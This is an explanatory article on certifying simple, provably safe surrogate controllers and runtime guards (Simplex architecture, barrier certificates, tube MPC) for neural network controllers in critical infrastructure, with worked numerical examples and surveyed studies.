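# Certifying verified surrogate controllers in place of learned controllers in critical infrastructure

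## What a verified surrogate controller is and what its proof covers

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on that system. Thermostats contain one, as do the governors that open a turbine's steam valve when the frequency of a power grid falls. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as short formulas, whose properties they could prove. A learned controller is instead a neural network whose parameters come from training on data or in simulation. It may well perform better than a formula, particularly when the system is complicated, but nobody can tell by reading its parameters what it will do in every state.

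A verified surrogate is a simple controller, proved safe under stated assumptions, that engineers use to replace a learned controller, override it or bound its actions. It is a natural fit for power grids, road vehicles and aircraft, where failures have serious consequences and regulators want evidence before anything goes into service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. However, the proof concerns a formula and some equations, while a regulator certifies a physical installation, which can differ from them in many ways.

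### The plant, its disturbances and the states it never leaves

Control engineers call the system being controlled, such as a car, the plant. A plant model is the set of equations describing how the plant's state responds to the controller's actions and to disturbances. The state is the list of numbers needed to predict what the plant will do next, such as the car's position and speed. A disturbance is any influence on the plant other than the controller's actions, such as a lost generator, a gust of wind, or another car braking.

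A single number will do for the state in an example. Let

x' = x + u + d,

where x is the state now, x' the state one step later, u the action and d the disturbance. One may picture x as the deviation of a grid's frequency from its proper value, scaled so that equipment starts to disconnect beyond 1. Safety then means |x| ≤ 1. With no action at all the disturbances pile up: a steady d = 0.2 carries the state from 0 to 1 in five steps and over the limit in the sixth. Let the surrogate be u = −0.5x, which cancels half of the current deviation at each step and leaves x' = 0.5x + d.

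The proof has to start from a disturbance set, the range of disturbances for which it holds, because a single disturbance of d = 3 is enough to make this controller unsafe. Here the disturbance set is |d| ≤ 0.2. If the state is between −1 and 1, then |x'| is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the next state is also between −1 and 1, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves while disturbances stay in the disturbance set. This arithmetic covers all starting points in the interval, all sequences of permitted disturbances and all future time, which no amount of simulation can do.

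Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance is a property of the plant and controller together. It is undefined until a controller is specified, and changing the controller may change whether it holds. The proof just given applies to the plant under u = −0.5x and does not yet establish anything about the same plant under a network.

In the example, every acceptable state lies in the invariant set, which is unusual. In an illustration from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. If full braking removes one unit of speed per unit of time, a car at distance s can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2s). That limit is 2 at a distance of 2, and 1 at a distance of 0.5. The states that satisfy this inequality form an invariant set under full braking. A safety mechanism has to keep the car inside that set,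 because if it waits until the car is close to the wall, it may be too late to stop.

For larger systems nobody finds invariant sets by inspection. The usual instrument is a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and which proves that a set is invariant. *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, credits the basic theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, give a version for systems that move in steps. Without its adjustable thresholds, it comes to three conditions on a function B:

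1. B is zero or less at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it is zero or less at the next step, for every disturbance in the disturbance set.

In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 qualifies because B(x') is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3. This result depends on the last clause of the third condition, and if the disturbance set is widened to |d| ≤ 0.6, the same function no longer certifies anything. Alavi and colleagues add that a system is safe exactly when some barrier certificate exists for it, though finding one can be difficult. Even when the plant's equations are polynomials, for which automatic methods exist, Hobbs and colleagues rate the amount of computation needed as moderate to high.

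### Why a network is harder to prove safe

The proof for u = −0.5x was short because the next state increases linearly with both x and d. The worst case must therefore occur at a corner, where x is 1 or −1 and d is 0.2 or −0.2, so calculating the next state at those four corners completes the proof.

A network has no such corners. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the worst case may occur in any of them. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) discusses a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu that uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. *Reluplex*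 (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. It also proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Its algorithm first solves the linear part without the on-off conditions, then uses the resulting bounds to identify many units that must always be on or always be off, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

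Tools of this kind have improved a great deal since, and the yearly competition among them has reached its seventh round, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They can now verify large networks, provided that the question concerns the network alone. In a closed loop, the controller's action changes the plant's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still calls scalability the central obstacle for such systems, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear equations that autonomous machines need. Duration is another obstacle, since a proof that covers only a few hundred steps is of little use to a grid operator. Many closed-loop tools compute, step by step, a region that must contain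 the state, and each step adds some approximation error. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) notes that these errors compound until a guarantee for unlimited time is out of reach.

Sirman and colleagues avoid this problem in their own case study, a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can injure the kidneys at high concentrations. They found a property of a single dosing decision that is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely. At every safe concentration, the chosen dose must raise the concentration, at its peak, by no more than the gap between that concentration and the limit. An automatic verifier can check this for the network. A proof assistant, software that checks a mathematical argument line by line, then confirms that the property implies safety after any number of doses. The analogue in the scalar example is |x + u| ≤ 0.8 at every x between −1 and 1.

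So a direct proof for a network is possible. But the vancomycin network has only five inputs, of which only the concentration matters to the proof, and the plant model treats the patient's body as one well-mixed volume. Surrogates appeal to engineers because most plants are more complex than this.

### Replacing, comparing and guarding

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to run it in place of the network. The proof then applies directly to the controller in service, provided the hardware and code implement it correctly. The system can also tolerate larger disturbances than the proof assumes. From anywhere in the interval, the surrogate brings the state to within 0.5 of zero before the disturbance acts, so |x'| ≤ 0.5 + |d|, and the system stays safe up to |d| = 0.5, two and a half times the assumed bound. Beyond that it fails, though not always immediately. For example, a steady d = 0.51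 takes the state from 0 past the limit at the sixth step. Replacing the network also gives up the benefits it was meant to provide. If the network had learned to leave small deviations alone, for instance, it would have reduced battery wear, whereas the surrogate acts on every deviation.

A surrogate can also stay outside the control loop and serve as a reference. The network runs the plant, and engineers prove that the action gap e, the largest difference between the network's action and the surrogate's over all states considered, is small. The network's action is then −0.5x + g, where |g| ≤ e, and the next state is 0.5x + g + d. The deviation g affects the next state in the same way as the disturbance d, so |x'| ≤ 0.5 + e + |d|, and the system is safe when |d| + e ≤ 0.5. Under the assumed |d| ≤ 0.2, the gap can be as large as 0.3. With a gap of 0.1, the system stays safe under disturbances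 up to 0.4.

This approach still requires a proof that the network's action stays within 0.3 of the surrogate's at every state. Comparing the two at a thousand sample states is not enough, since the largest difference may lie between the samples. But the property concerns the network alone, and present tools handle that kind of problem best. The more serious drawback is that the condition rejects some safe networks. An action of 0.8 at x = 0 differs from the surrogate's by 0.8, far more than the permitted 0.3, yet the next state cannot exceed 1 under the assumed disturbances. The battery-sparing network may do nothing while |x| ≤ 0.6, but beyond that it must act even if the plant does not need it to.

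A runtime guard checks each action of the learned controller and substitutes a safe one when needed. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter or, when it switches to a fallback controller, a Simplex architecture. In the simplest procedure, which Hobbs and colleagues set out, the guard uses the plant model at each step to compute the state that the proposed action would produce. If that state lies in the invariant set, the guard lets the action through; otherwise it applies the fallback controller's action. Where there are disturbances, the check must succeed for all of them. In the example, the requirement that |x + u + d| ≤ 1 for every |d| ≤ 0.2 reduces to |x + u| ≤ 0.8. Without the guard, a verifier would have to prove this condition for the network in advance. The surrogate −0.5x, used as the fallback, always meets the condition because |x + u| is then at most 0.5.

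As long as disturbances stay within 0.2, this guard keeps the system safe with any network, even a badly trained one. A new version of the network needs no new proof, which also makes the guard very attractive to a certifier. The battery-sparing network may now do nothing while |x| is at most 0.8.

Now suppose the disturbance is 0.3, x = 0.6, and the network's action is 0.2. The sum is 0.8, so the guard lets the action through, and the next state is 1.1. The network's next action might be −0.3, which brings the sum back to 0.8 and keeps the state at 1.1 for as long as the disturbance lasts. The guard never intervenes, so its intervention log would be empty. With the same disturbance and starting point, the surrogate alone would keep the state at 0.6.

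More generally, a guard that allows every action with |x + u| ≤ c, for any c from 0.5 to 1, protects the system against disturbances up to |d| = 1 − c. At c = 0.5, it matches replacement. At c = 0.8, it protects only against the assumed disturbances if the network uses the whole allowance. A network that stays further within the limit might survive disturbances of 0.3 or 0.4, but the guard is useful because it requires no knowledge of the network, so its proof has to cover networks that use the whole allowance. Guarding with c = 0.8 therefore gives the network more freedom of action but loses the surrogate's extra margin of 0.3, which replacement keeps.

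One reason to choose 0.8 over 0.5 is that interventions can themselves cause problems. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a guard fitted to American F-16 fighters from 2014, takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers nevertheless ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's opinion that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore wanted each recovery to start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. That was sensible for the system's purpose, but designing a guard that users will accept pushes it towards late intervention and a wide allowance, which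 leave the thinnest margin against unforeseen disturbances.

How the guard intervenes also matters. Some guards choose the permitted action nearest to the proposed one instead of switching to a fallback. If the network proposes 0.5 at x = 0.6, the guard must refuse it. Switching to the surrogate substitutes −0.3, and even at d = 0.3 the next state is only 0.6. The nearest permitted action is 0.2, at the edge of the allowance, and at d = 0.3 it makes the next state 1.1. With this sort of guard, even a network that isn't choosing the worst possible actions can use the whole allowance, because every correction lands on the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues favour such filters for their smoothness, and designers can tune them to begin correcting earlier, but they can leave less margin than a switch to the surrogate.

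### The origin of the Simplex architecture

The idea of backing up a complicated controller with a simple one predates the current interest in neural networks. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the early 1990s for upgrading industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down. Duplicate computers that vote on each output did not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if engineers upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

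Sha and colleagues dropped the requirement that redundant controllers agree, and required only that each satisfy the same constraints on the state of the plant. They compared the controllers to baby formula and mother's milk: one is better, but both are sufficient for basic nutrition. A trusted safety controller could take over whenever the experimental software drove the plant towards an unsafe state. To demonstrate this, they connected a personal computer to an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base, and invited audience members to put bugs into the control program while it ran. The experimental software could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

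Sha later named the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 article. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with a sorting example. A system has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. It runs the fast one, checks that the output is in order, which takes little time, and falls back on the slow one if the check fails or the time runs out. The result is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. Control needs a different check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is the right one. It is enough to check that the simple controller can still recover from the state that follows the command. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The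 normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable.

Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008), supervised by Sha, recast Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. This technique extends easily to neural networks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) assume from the outset that the network is untrustworthy and run it in a separate partition of the computer, so that a crash, a late answer or a cyberattack there cannot affect the fallback. In their experiments with a pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

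The pendulum experiment is a better example for a certifier than the rover experiment. Nesti and colleagues had equations for the pendulum and could calculate a region from which the fallback recovers. For the rover, they judged it too difficult to write equations that covered the dangerous situations, so they set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. These limits are a reasonable precaution, but they do not make the fallback a verified surrogate, because without a plant model nobody has proved that any set of states is invariant.

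### The top of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether or not the law demands one, an argument that rests on a surrogate needs three claims at the top:

1. The surrogate is safe under the stated assumptions.
2. The deployed system inherits that safety.
3. The assumptions hold in the field.

In the scalar example, the first claim is the inequality 0.5 + 0.2 ≤ 1. In more complex cases, proving the claim may take a long computation, but the proof is still mathematical, so an independent reviewer or a proof-checking program can recheck it.

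The evidence for the second claim depends on how the surrogate is used. If it replaces the learned controller, the code in service must compute −0.5x and deliver it on time. If it serves as a reference, engineers need a bound on the action gap of the network that is running, and retraining the network voids that bound. If it serves as a guard, engineers must show, according to Sha, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component meets its deadlines, and that it functions correctly despite every fault the design allows for. The evidence for a guard should also cover sensor error. If the measured state can be off by 0.1, the guard can allow actions for which the true x + u is as much as 0.9, and a disturbance of 0.2, which is within the assumed set, then takes the state to 1.1. When the surrogate runs on its own, it halves the measurement error,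 and the state stays within 0.75.

The third claim is about the physical world, so no theorem can prove it. Evidence that disturbances stay below 0.2, and that the plant obeys x' = x + u + d, has to come from measurement and operating experience. Hobbs and colleagues say that when a real system departs significantly from its model, the guarantees derived from the model are invalid. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same point as a rule for composing proofs, that a guarantee about a component is meaningful only when someone has shown that its assumptions about the environment hold.

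An error in the model can do the same damage as a larger disturbance. Suppose half the batteries are out of service and each action has only half its intended effect. Under the surrogate, the missing half of the action is at most 0.25. Adding a disturbance of 0.2 gives 0.45, which is within the 0.5 that replacement tolerates. Under the guard, a network at x = 1 whose action is −0.2 passes the check, but the plant moves only to 0.9, and the same disturbance carries it to 1.1. The scrutiny a regulator must give the third claim therefore depends on how the designer met the second. If the true bound on disturbances is 0.3 rather than 0.2, the error is harmless under replacement and for a network with an action gap of up to 0.2, but it voids the guarantee of a guard set at 0.8.

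## A short program verified in place of a neural network

A safety case of this kind starts from a surrogate, but most plants have no ready formula as simple as −0.5x. Engineers can instead extract a surrogate from the learned controller. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and complete method for doing this. It starts with a network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with a numerical reward for good behaviour. A search fits a short program to the network's actions, and a solver looks for a proof that the program is safe. The program and its proof then serve as a runtime guard for the network. The method needs only the network's outputs, so the network's internal structure hardly matters.

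### Fitting a formula to the network

The running example is an inverted pendulum. Its state is the angle η and the angular velocity ω, and the action is a push to one side or the other. The user supplies a sketch, which is a formula with blanks, here θ₁ and θ₂ in θ₁η + θ₂ω. The search starts with both blanks at zero, runs the program in simulation, and compares the program's action with the network's at each state the program reaches. A run scores lower the more the two actions differ, and much lower if the pendulum enters an unsafe state. The search then tries a small random change to the blanks and the opposite change, and moves towards whichever scores better. For a pendulum that must not tip past 90°, it arrived at −12.05η − 5.87ω, which gives a hard push to the left when the pendulum leans right and is still moving right.

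Fitting programs to networks was not new. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes two methods of the period, NDPS and PROPEL, and a difficulty known as the representation gap, which is that a network may do things that no program in the chosen language can express. PROPEL addresses this by training the network to stay close to what the programs can imitate. Zhu and colleagues accept the gap because their program only has to match the network's safety, not its performance. They cite robots that can stand up under a linear controller but cannot learn to walk efficiently with one.

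Even when a two-term formula is enough to control a system, a neural network can help find it. Zhu and colleagues tried to train such a formula directly for a pendulum, where the pushes had to stay between −1 and 1, and failed despite much tuning. They quickly found one that worked when they used the network as a guide. This was only one experiment on one plant, and some of the same researchers later stopped using the network as a guide.

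### The proof and its branches

The proof is a barrier certificate, here a polynomial E in the state variables. The conditions on starting and unsafe states are the usual ones, but the third condition is stricter and requires that E never increase from one step to the next. The user picks the highest power allowed, usually the fourth, and the solver looks for the coefficients. If two polynomials meet the conditions, so does their average, so the solver can use fast convex optimisation methods.

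Often no single formula can be proved safe from every starting state. Zhu and colleagues then use counterexample-guided synthesis, which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces back to the automatic writing of software. A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier checks it, and any counterexample goes back to the learner. In the pendulum work, a counterexample is a starting state that no proof covers yet. This is weaker than a usual counterexample, because the solver can fail to find a proof without finding any danger.

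The procedure picks a starting state and tries to fit and prove a formula for all starting states at once. If that fails, it halves the radius of the region around the chosen state and tries again. When a proof succeeds, it stores the formula with its invariant set, then looks for a starting state outside all the stored sets, stopping when there are none left. In principle the regions could shrink forever, but the procedure finished on every system the researchers tried.

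For a pendulum that must stay within 23° of upright, the result has three branches:

1. If E₁(η, ω) ≤ 0, apply −17.28η − 10.09ω.
2. Otherwise, if E₂(η, ω) ≤ 0, apply −17.34η − 10.74ω.
3. Otherwise, if E₃(η, ω) ≤ 0, apply −25.79η − 16.25ω.
4. Otherwise, abort.

Each E is a polynomial with thirteen terms. For a motionless pendulum leaning 20° in the negative direction, E₁ is about −108 (with angles in radians), so the first branch applies. If the pendulum leans 20° the other way, E₁ is about 472 and E₂ about 39, but E₃ is about −96, so the third branch applies and pushes 1.5 times as hard as the first would. E₃ changes sign just past 22°, a little inside the limit. The physics is the same on both sides, so the asymmetry presumably reflects the order in which the search happened to cover the starting states.

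The branches together keep the system safe even where no single branch would. While the state is in the first invariant set, the first formula keeps it there. If the state is only in the second set, the second formula keeps it there unless it enters the first set, where the first formula takes over. The union of the sets is therefore invariant, and the program never reaches "abort" if it starts from a permitted state.

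VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree, a cascade of yes-or-no tests on single measurements, to imitate a neural network. It doesn't consider safety during this search, and a verifier checks the tree afterwards. Bastani and colleagues proved trees correct for the first 10 steps of cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 21 trees in the same way and checked three high-scoring ones over 200 steps. All three passed the first 10 steps, but none could be proved safe for 200, and two had real failures. In one tree, 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure, which a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss. König and colleagues then used the verifier during training, retraining trees from the regions where the proof failed. On cart-pole this raised the average number of proved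 steps from 64 to at least 93. They assume that the system's equations are known and that there are no disturbances.

### Why the network needs a guard

Verifying the program proves nothing about the network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may behave in ways that the simpler program does not capture. The search only made the two similar on average, along the paths that the program took.

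Verifying a short program can guarantee little about the neural network it imitates, even when the two usually agree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that steer simulated drones into decision trees that chose the same action 97.9% of the time. They computed a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees over a 200-step episode. In the worst case, each disagreement causes a collision, so the bound for the networks is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal call this bound vacuous, since a probability can't exceed 1. To keep it under their 1% threshold, the trees and networks would have to agree on 99.9965% of decisions. They relied instead on simulations of the networks, in which collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes.

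Zhu and colleagues restore the guarantee with a runtime guard, which checks each predicted state against the union of invariant sets and uses the program's action if the state falls outside them. In one test, they took a network trained for the 90° limit and allowed the pendulum to swing only 30°, as on a Segway. Without a guard, the network broke the new limit 41 times in 1,000 runs. With a guard built for that limit, it never did, and the guard overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions.

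### Fifteen simulated systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems, running each one 1,000 times. Each run had 5,000 steps of a hundredth of a second, or 50 seconds in total. On seven of the systems, including a satellite and a data centre cooling system, the unguarded network never failed and the guard never intervened. On the other eight, the unguarded network failed, and the guard prevented every failure. The table below shows five of those eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps the system needs to settle.

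| System | State variables | Failures of the bare network | Guard interventions | Added running time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
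| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The simulations use the same kind of plant model as the proof, so the absence of failures under the guard shows that the code behaves as proved, but not that the equations describe a real pendulum.

Replacing the network outright would be the simplest arrangement to certify, but the last two columns show a reason to keep it. With the program alone, all 15 systems took longer to settle, and the self-driving car took three and a half times as long.

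The guard also adds overhead, which ranged from 2% to 21%, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a few per cent at most. It was highest for the oscillator, because the network kept the system close to the safety limit. The number of interventions is a poor measure of near-accidents. On the oscillator, 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary. In the 8-car platoon, the network often repeated its mistake straight after a correction, so the guard had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

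Raising the degree of the certificate polynomial makes it more flexible and can reduce the number of interventions. In a separate comparison on the pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. On the self-driving car, the same change cut interventions by only 4% and raised the overhead from 7% to 27%, because the guard has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. For the 8-car platoon, the solver found no degree-8 certificate within two hours.

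Zhu and colleagues also claim that the method protects networks in environments the networks were not trained in. Their tests support this only when someone tells the tool what has changed. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Given the new weight, the tool built a new guard in 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size, and the new guard prevented every failure. The old guard's proof does not cover the heavier pendulum, and the method would not alert an operator who had not noticed the change.

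### A bound from a distribution that has none

The model represents disturbances as a term d added to the rate of change of the state. This term must also account for whatever the equations leave out, including the error from approximating continuous motion with short steps. The proof needs upper and lower limits on d. Zhu and colleagues assume that tight limits "can be accurately estimated at runtime" by fitting a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions.

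A normal distribution has no limits, so anyone who fits one must decide where to cut it off. At three standard deviations, 0.27% of draws fall outside the cutoff, which is 13 or 14 in a run of 5,000 steps. At six standard deviations, only two draws in a billion fall outside, but a controller that acts 100 times a second takes more than 3 billion steps a year and would average about six violations in that time. These figures also assume that the normal distribution is accurate far out in its tails, where a sample of ordinary operation has little or no data.

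One violation does not necessarily cause an accident, because a state in the middle of the invariant set is far from the boundary. But the theorem does not cover what happens after a violation. The safety case would need a second, probabilistic argument about how often violations occur and how close together they are, and the 2019 method does not provide one.

Estimating the limits at runtime also creates a timing problem, because the solver uses them before the system goes into service. If the estimate later widens, the old proof no longer holds. Judging by the benchmarks, a new synthesis may take from 41 seconds to 20 minutes, which is longer than a pendulum takes to fall.

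Limits on a disturbance can also come from direct measurement instead of a fitted distribution. In the lane-keeping benchmark, the disturbance is the curvature of the road, which engineers can measure along a given route. Those measurements seem to me a much better basis for a disturbance set than a bell curve, though they cover only the roads that have been measured.

The published method requires that E never increase, which can be too strict for a plant with persistent disturbances. In the scalar example x' = 0.5x + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2, one disturbance can carry the state from 0 to any y between −0.2 and 0.2, and another can carry it straight back. If E never increases, then E(0) ≥ E(y) ≥ E(0), so E is constant on that interval. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones. It is enough for safety that E stays at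 zero or below once it is there, and x² − 1 satisfies this weaker condition. For a plant with persistent disturbances, a reviewer should find out which condition the solver checked.

The other detail is that the guard in the published algorithm tests one predicted next state. If that prediction leaves out the disturbance, the guard in the scalar example allows every action with |x + u| ≤ 1 instead of |x + u| ≤ 0.8, so even the smallest disturbance can push the state over the limit.

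### Later guards

Xiong and Jagannathan, two of the four researchers behind the 2019 method, stopped fitting programs to the network in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They found that imitating a network often fails to produce a provably safe controller when the network pursues complicated goals besides safety. Instead, they generate a family of linear controllers by a standard textbook method and search for a sequence of them, switching every 100 steps, that keeps all reachable states safe. The 2019 tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of 20 test systems. The new tool handled a system with 896 state variables in about 49 minutes on average, although that system was a stack of 32 helicopter models, which may be easier than a single plant with 896 interacting variables.

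More usefully for a certifier, Xiong and Jagannathan state the largest disturbance per step that each proof covers, such as 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.002 for the helicopter. Their guard allows the network's action if every state it could lead to under the real disturbances is one the verified controller could also have reached under the larger disturbances covered by the proof. It also accepts states inside the original starting region. Otherwise, the real disturbances and the network's departures from the surrogate must together stay within the proof's disturbance limit. The proofs cover only 500 or 1,000 steps, and the plant must be linear or have a linear approximation whose error fits within the same limit.

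*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) keeps the counterexample loop and makes the disturbance set an explicit input. It trains a controller alongside the barrier function but does not verify the controller, because training one that is valid in every state would take far more samples. Other recent work changes the source of the candidate. *BarrierBench* has language models write a controller and its barrier certificate together, as formulas with every number filled in. *Code to Control* (2026) produces controllers as ordinary Python programs for speed and readability. Python allows many operations that a polynomial solver cannot handle, so these controllers may not be provable even though they are readable.

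*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents the guard that intervenes least. It computes the action of a verified linear controller and substitutes that action if the network's differs from it by more than a threshold, without using the polynomial. For a quadcopter, the whole guard is the formula −0.48η − 1.29ω and the threshold 0.59. Over eight systems, it averaged 313 interventions per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for the 2019 guard, and added less than half as much running time. There were no failures under either guard.

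Even with fewer interventions, the guard removed most of the networks' speed advantage over the linear controllers. The bare networks settled in 13.3 steps on average, the guarded networks in 23.6, and the linear controllers alone in 25.1.

Shi and colleagues also gave up part of the proof. They verify the linear controller on a linear approximation of the plant with no disturbance term, but they choose the threshold by simulation, looking for a value that gives no failures and few needless interventions. With random thresholds, the guarded systems failed in 117 of 1,000 runs, compared with 79 for networks with no guard. Ten repetitions of the experiment amount to 10,000 runs for each system, and even 10,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

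A threshold of this kind can be proved safe. In the scalar example, a threshold of 0.3, the largest permitted action gap, would be safe with any network. At a threshold of 0.4, the state can reach 1.1, and a simulation might never include the combination of state, action and disturbance that takes it there.

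## Proving how far a network can stray from a certified controller

Choosing a threshold by simulation does not show how the network behaves in states that were never simulated. For some controllers, an optimisation solver can find the state where the network's action differs most from a certified controller's. If this difference is small enough, the safety proof for the certified controller also applies to the network. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this method to a DC-DC power converter, a circuit that turns one direct voltage into another.

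The certified controller, which in this case is slower than the network, is the surrogate. Some researchers instead call the learned controller the surrogate, as *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) does.

### Planning with a margin

The converter switches its supply on and off, and the controller sets the duty cycle, which is the fraction of time the supply is on. The plant model has two state variables, a current and a voltage. The controller must bring the voltage to 5 volts without letting it exceed 7, and keep the current below 0.2 amperes.

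The certified controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, it uses the plant model to plan the next several actions, choosing the plan that minimizes its objective function while respecting all the limits. It applies the first action, measures the state and plans again. The plan must end in a set that is invariant under a simple linear controller, so that a valid plan will also exist at the next step. Refineries and chemical plants have long used MPC, but their processes allow long intervals between actions. The converter needs an action every 100 microseconds. A network trained to imitate the planner can meet this deadline. The first network that Schwan and colleagues tested took at most 27.5 microseconds on a cheap 80 MHz chip.

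Ordinary MPC assumes that the plant follows the model exactly. Tube MPC allows for disturbances by planning for an imaginary plant without them and adding a correction proportional to the difference between the real state and the planned one. As long as disturbances stay in the disturbance set, this difference stays within a fixed range, so the real trajectory stays inside a tube around the plan. The controller tightens the plan's limits by the largest deviation the tube allows. If the voltage limit is 7 volts and disturbances can push the voltage 0.3 volts off the plan, the plan must stay below 6.7 volts.

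For the converter, the model is

x' = Ax + B(u + w), with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x holds the current and the voltage, u is the duty cycle, A and B are fixed tables of numbers, and w is a disturbance expressed as an error in the duty cycle. The tube theorem guarantees that the state respects its limits and converges to a small region around the target, whatever the sequence of disturbances up to 0.1.

### Searching for the worst state

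The search for the action gap is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Its unknowns include the state x, the certified controller's action u₁ and the network's action u₂, and it maximises |u₁ − u₂|. The constraints must force u₁ and u₂ to be exactly the actions the two controllers would take at x.

Suppose that the input a of one ReLU in the network lies between −2 and 3. Its output z = max(a, 0) is not linear in a, but with a variable β that is 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe it:

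- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + 2(1 − β)
- z ≤ 3β

If β = 1, the second and third inequalities give z = a. If β = 0, the first and last give z = 0. The constants 2 and 3 come from the range of a. Software computes this range in advance for every unit, and tighter ranges make the search faster.

The certified controller chooses its action by solving an optimisation problem. In the best plan, each limit is either reached exactly or has no influence on the solution, and another binary variable can encode which of the two holds. The remaining conditions for the best plan are linear because the plant model is linear and the objective is quadratic.

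The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the gap. It then fixes them one at a time to 0 or 1 and discards any branch whose upper bound is below a gap it has already found. When no branches remain, it has found the largest gap, up to rounding, and the state where it occurs. In the experiment with ordinary MPC, this state had zero current and 6.79 volts, far from the target and close to the voltage limit.

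Schwan and colleagues trained a network for each kind of MPC on 5,000 sampled states.

| | Ordinary MPC | Tube MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps planned ahead | 10 | 20 |
| Network | Small, with an optimisation problem as one layer | Two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs |
| Largest action gap | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| Permitted gap | None built in | 0.1 |
| Outcome | Proved stable by a separate check | Proved stable and within limits |

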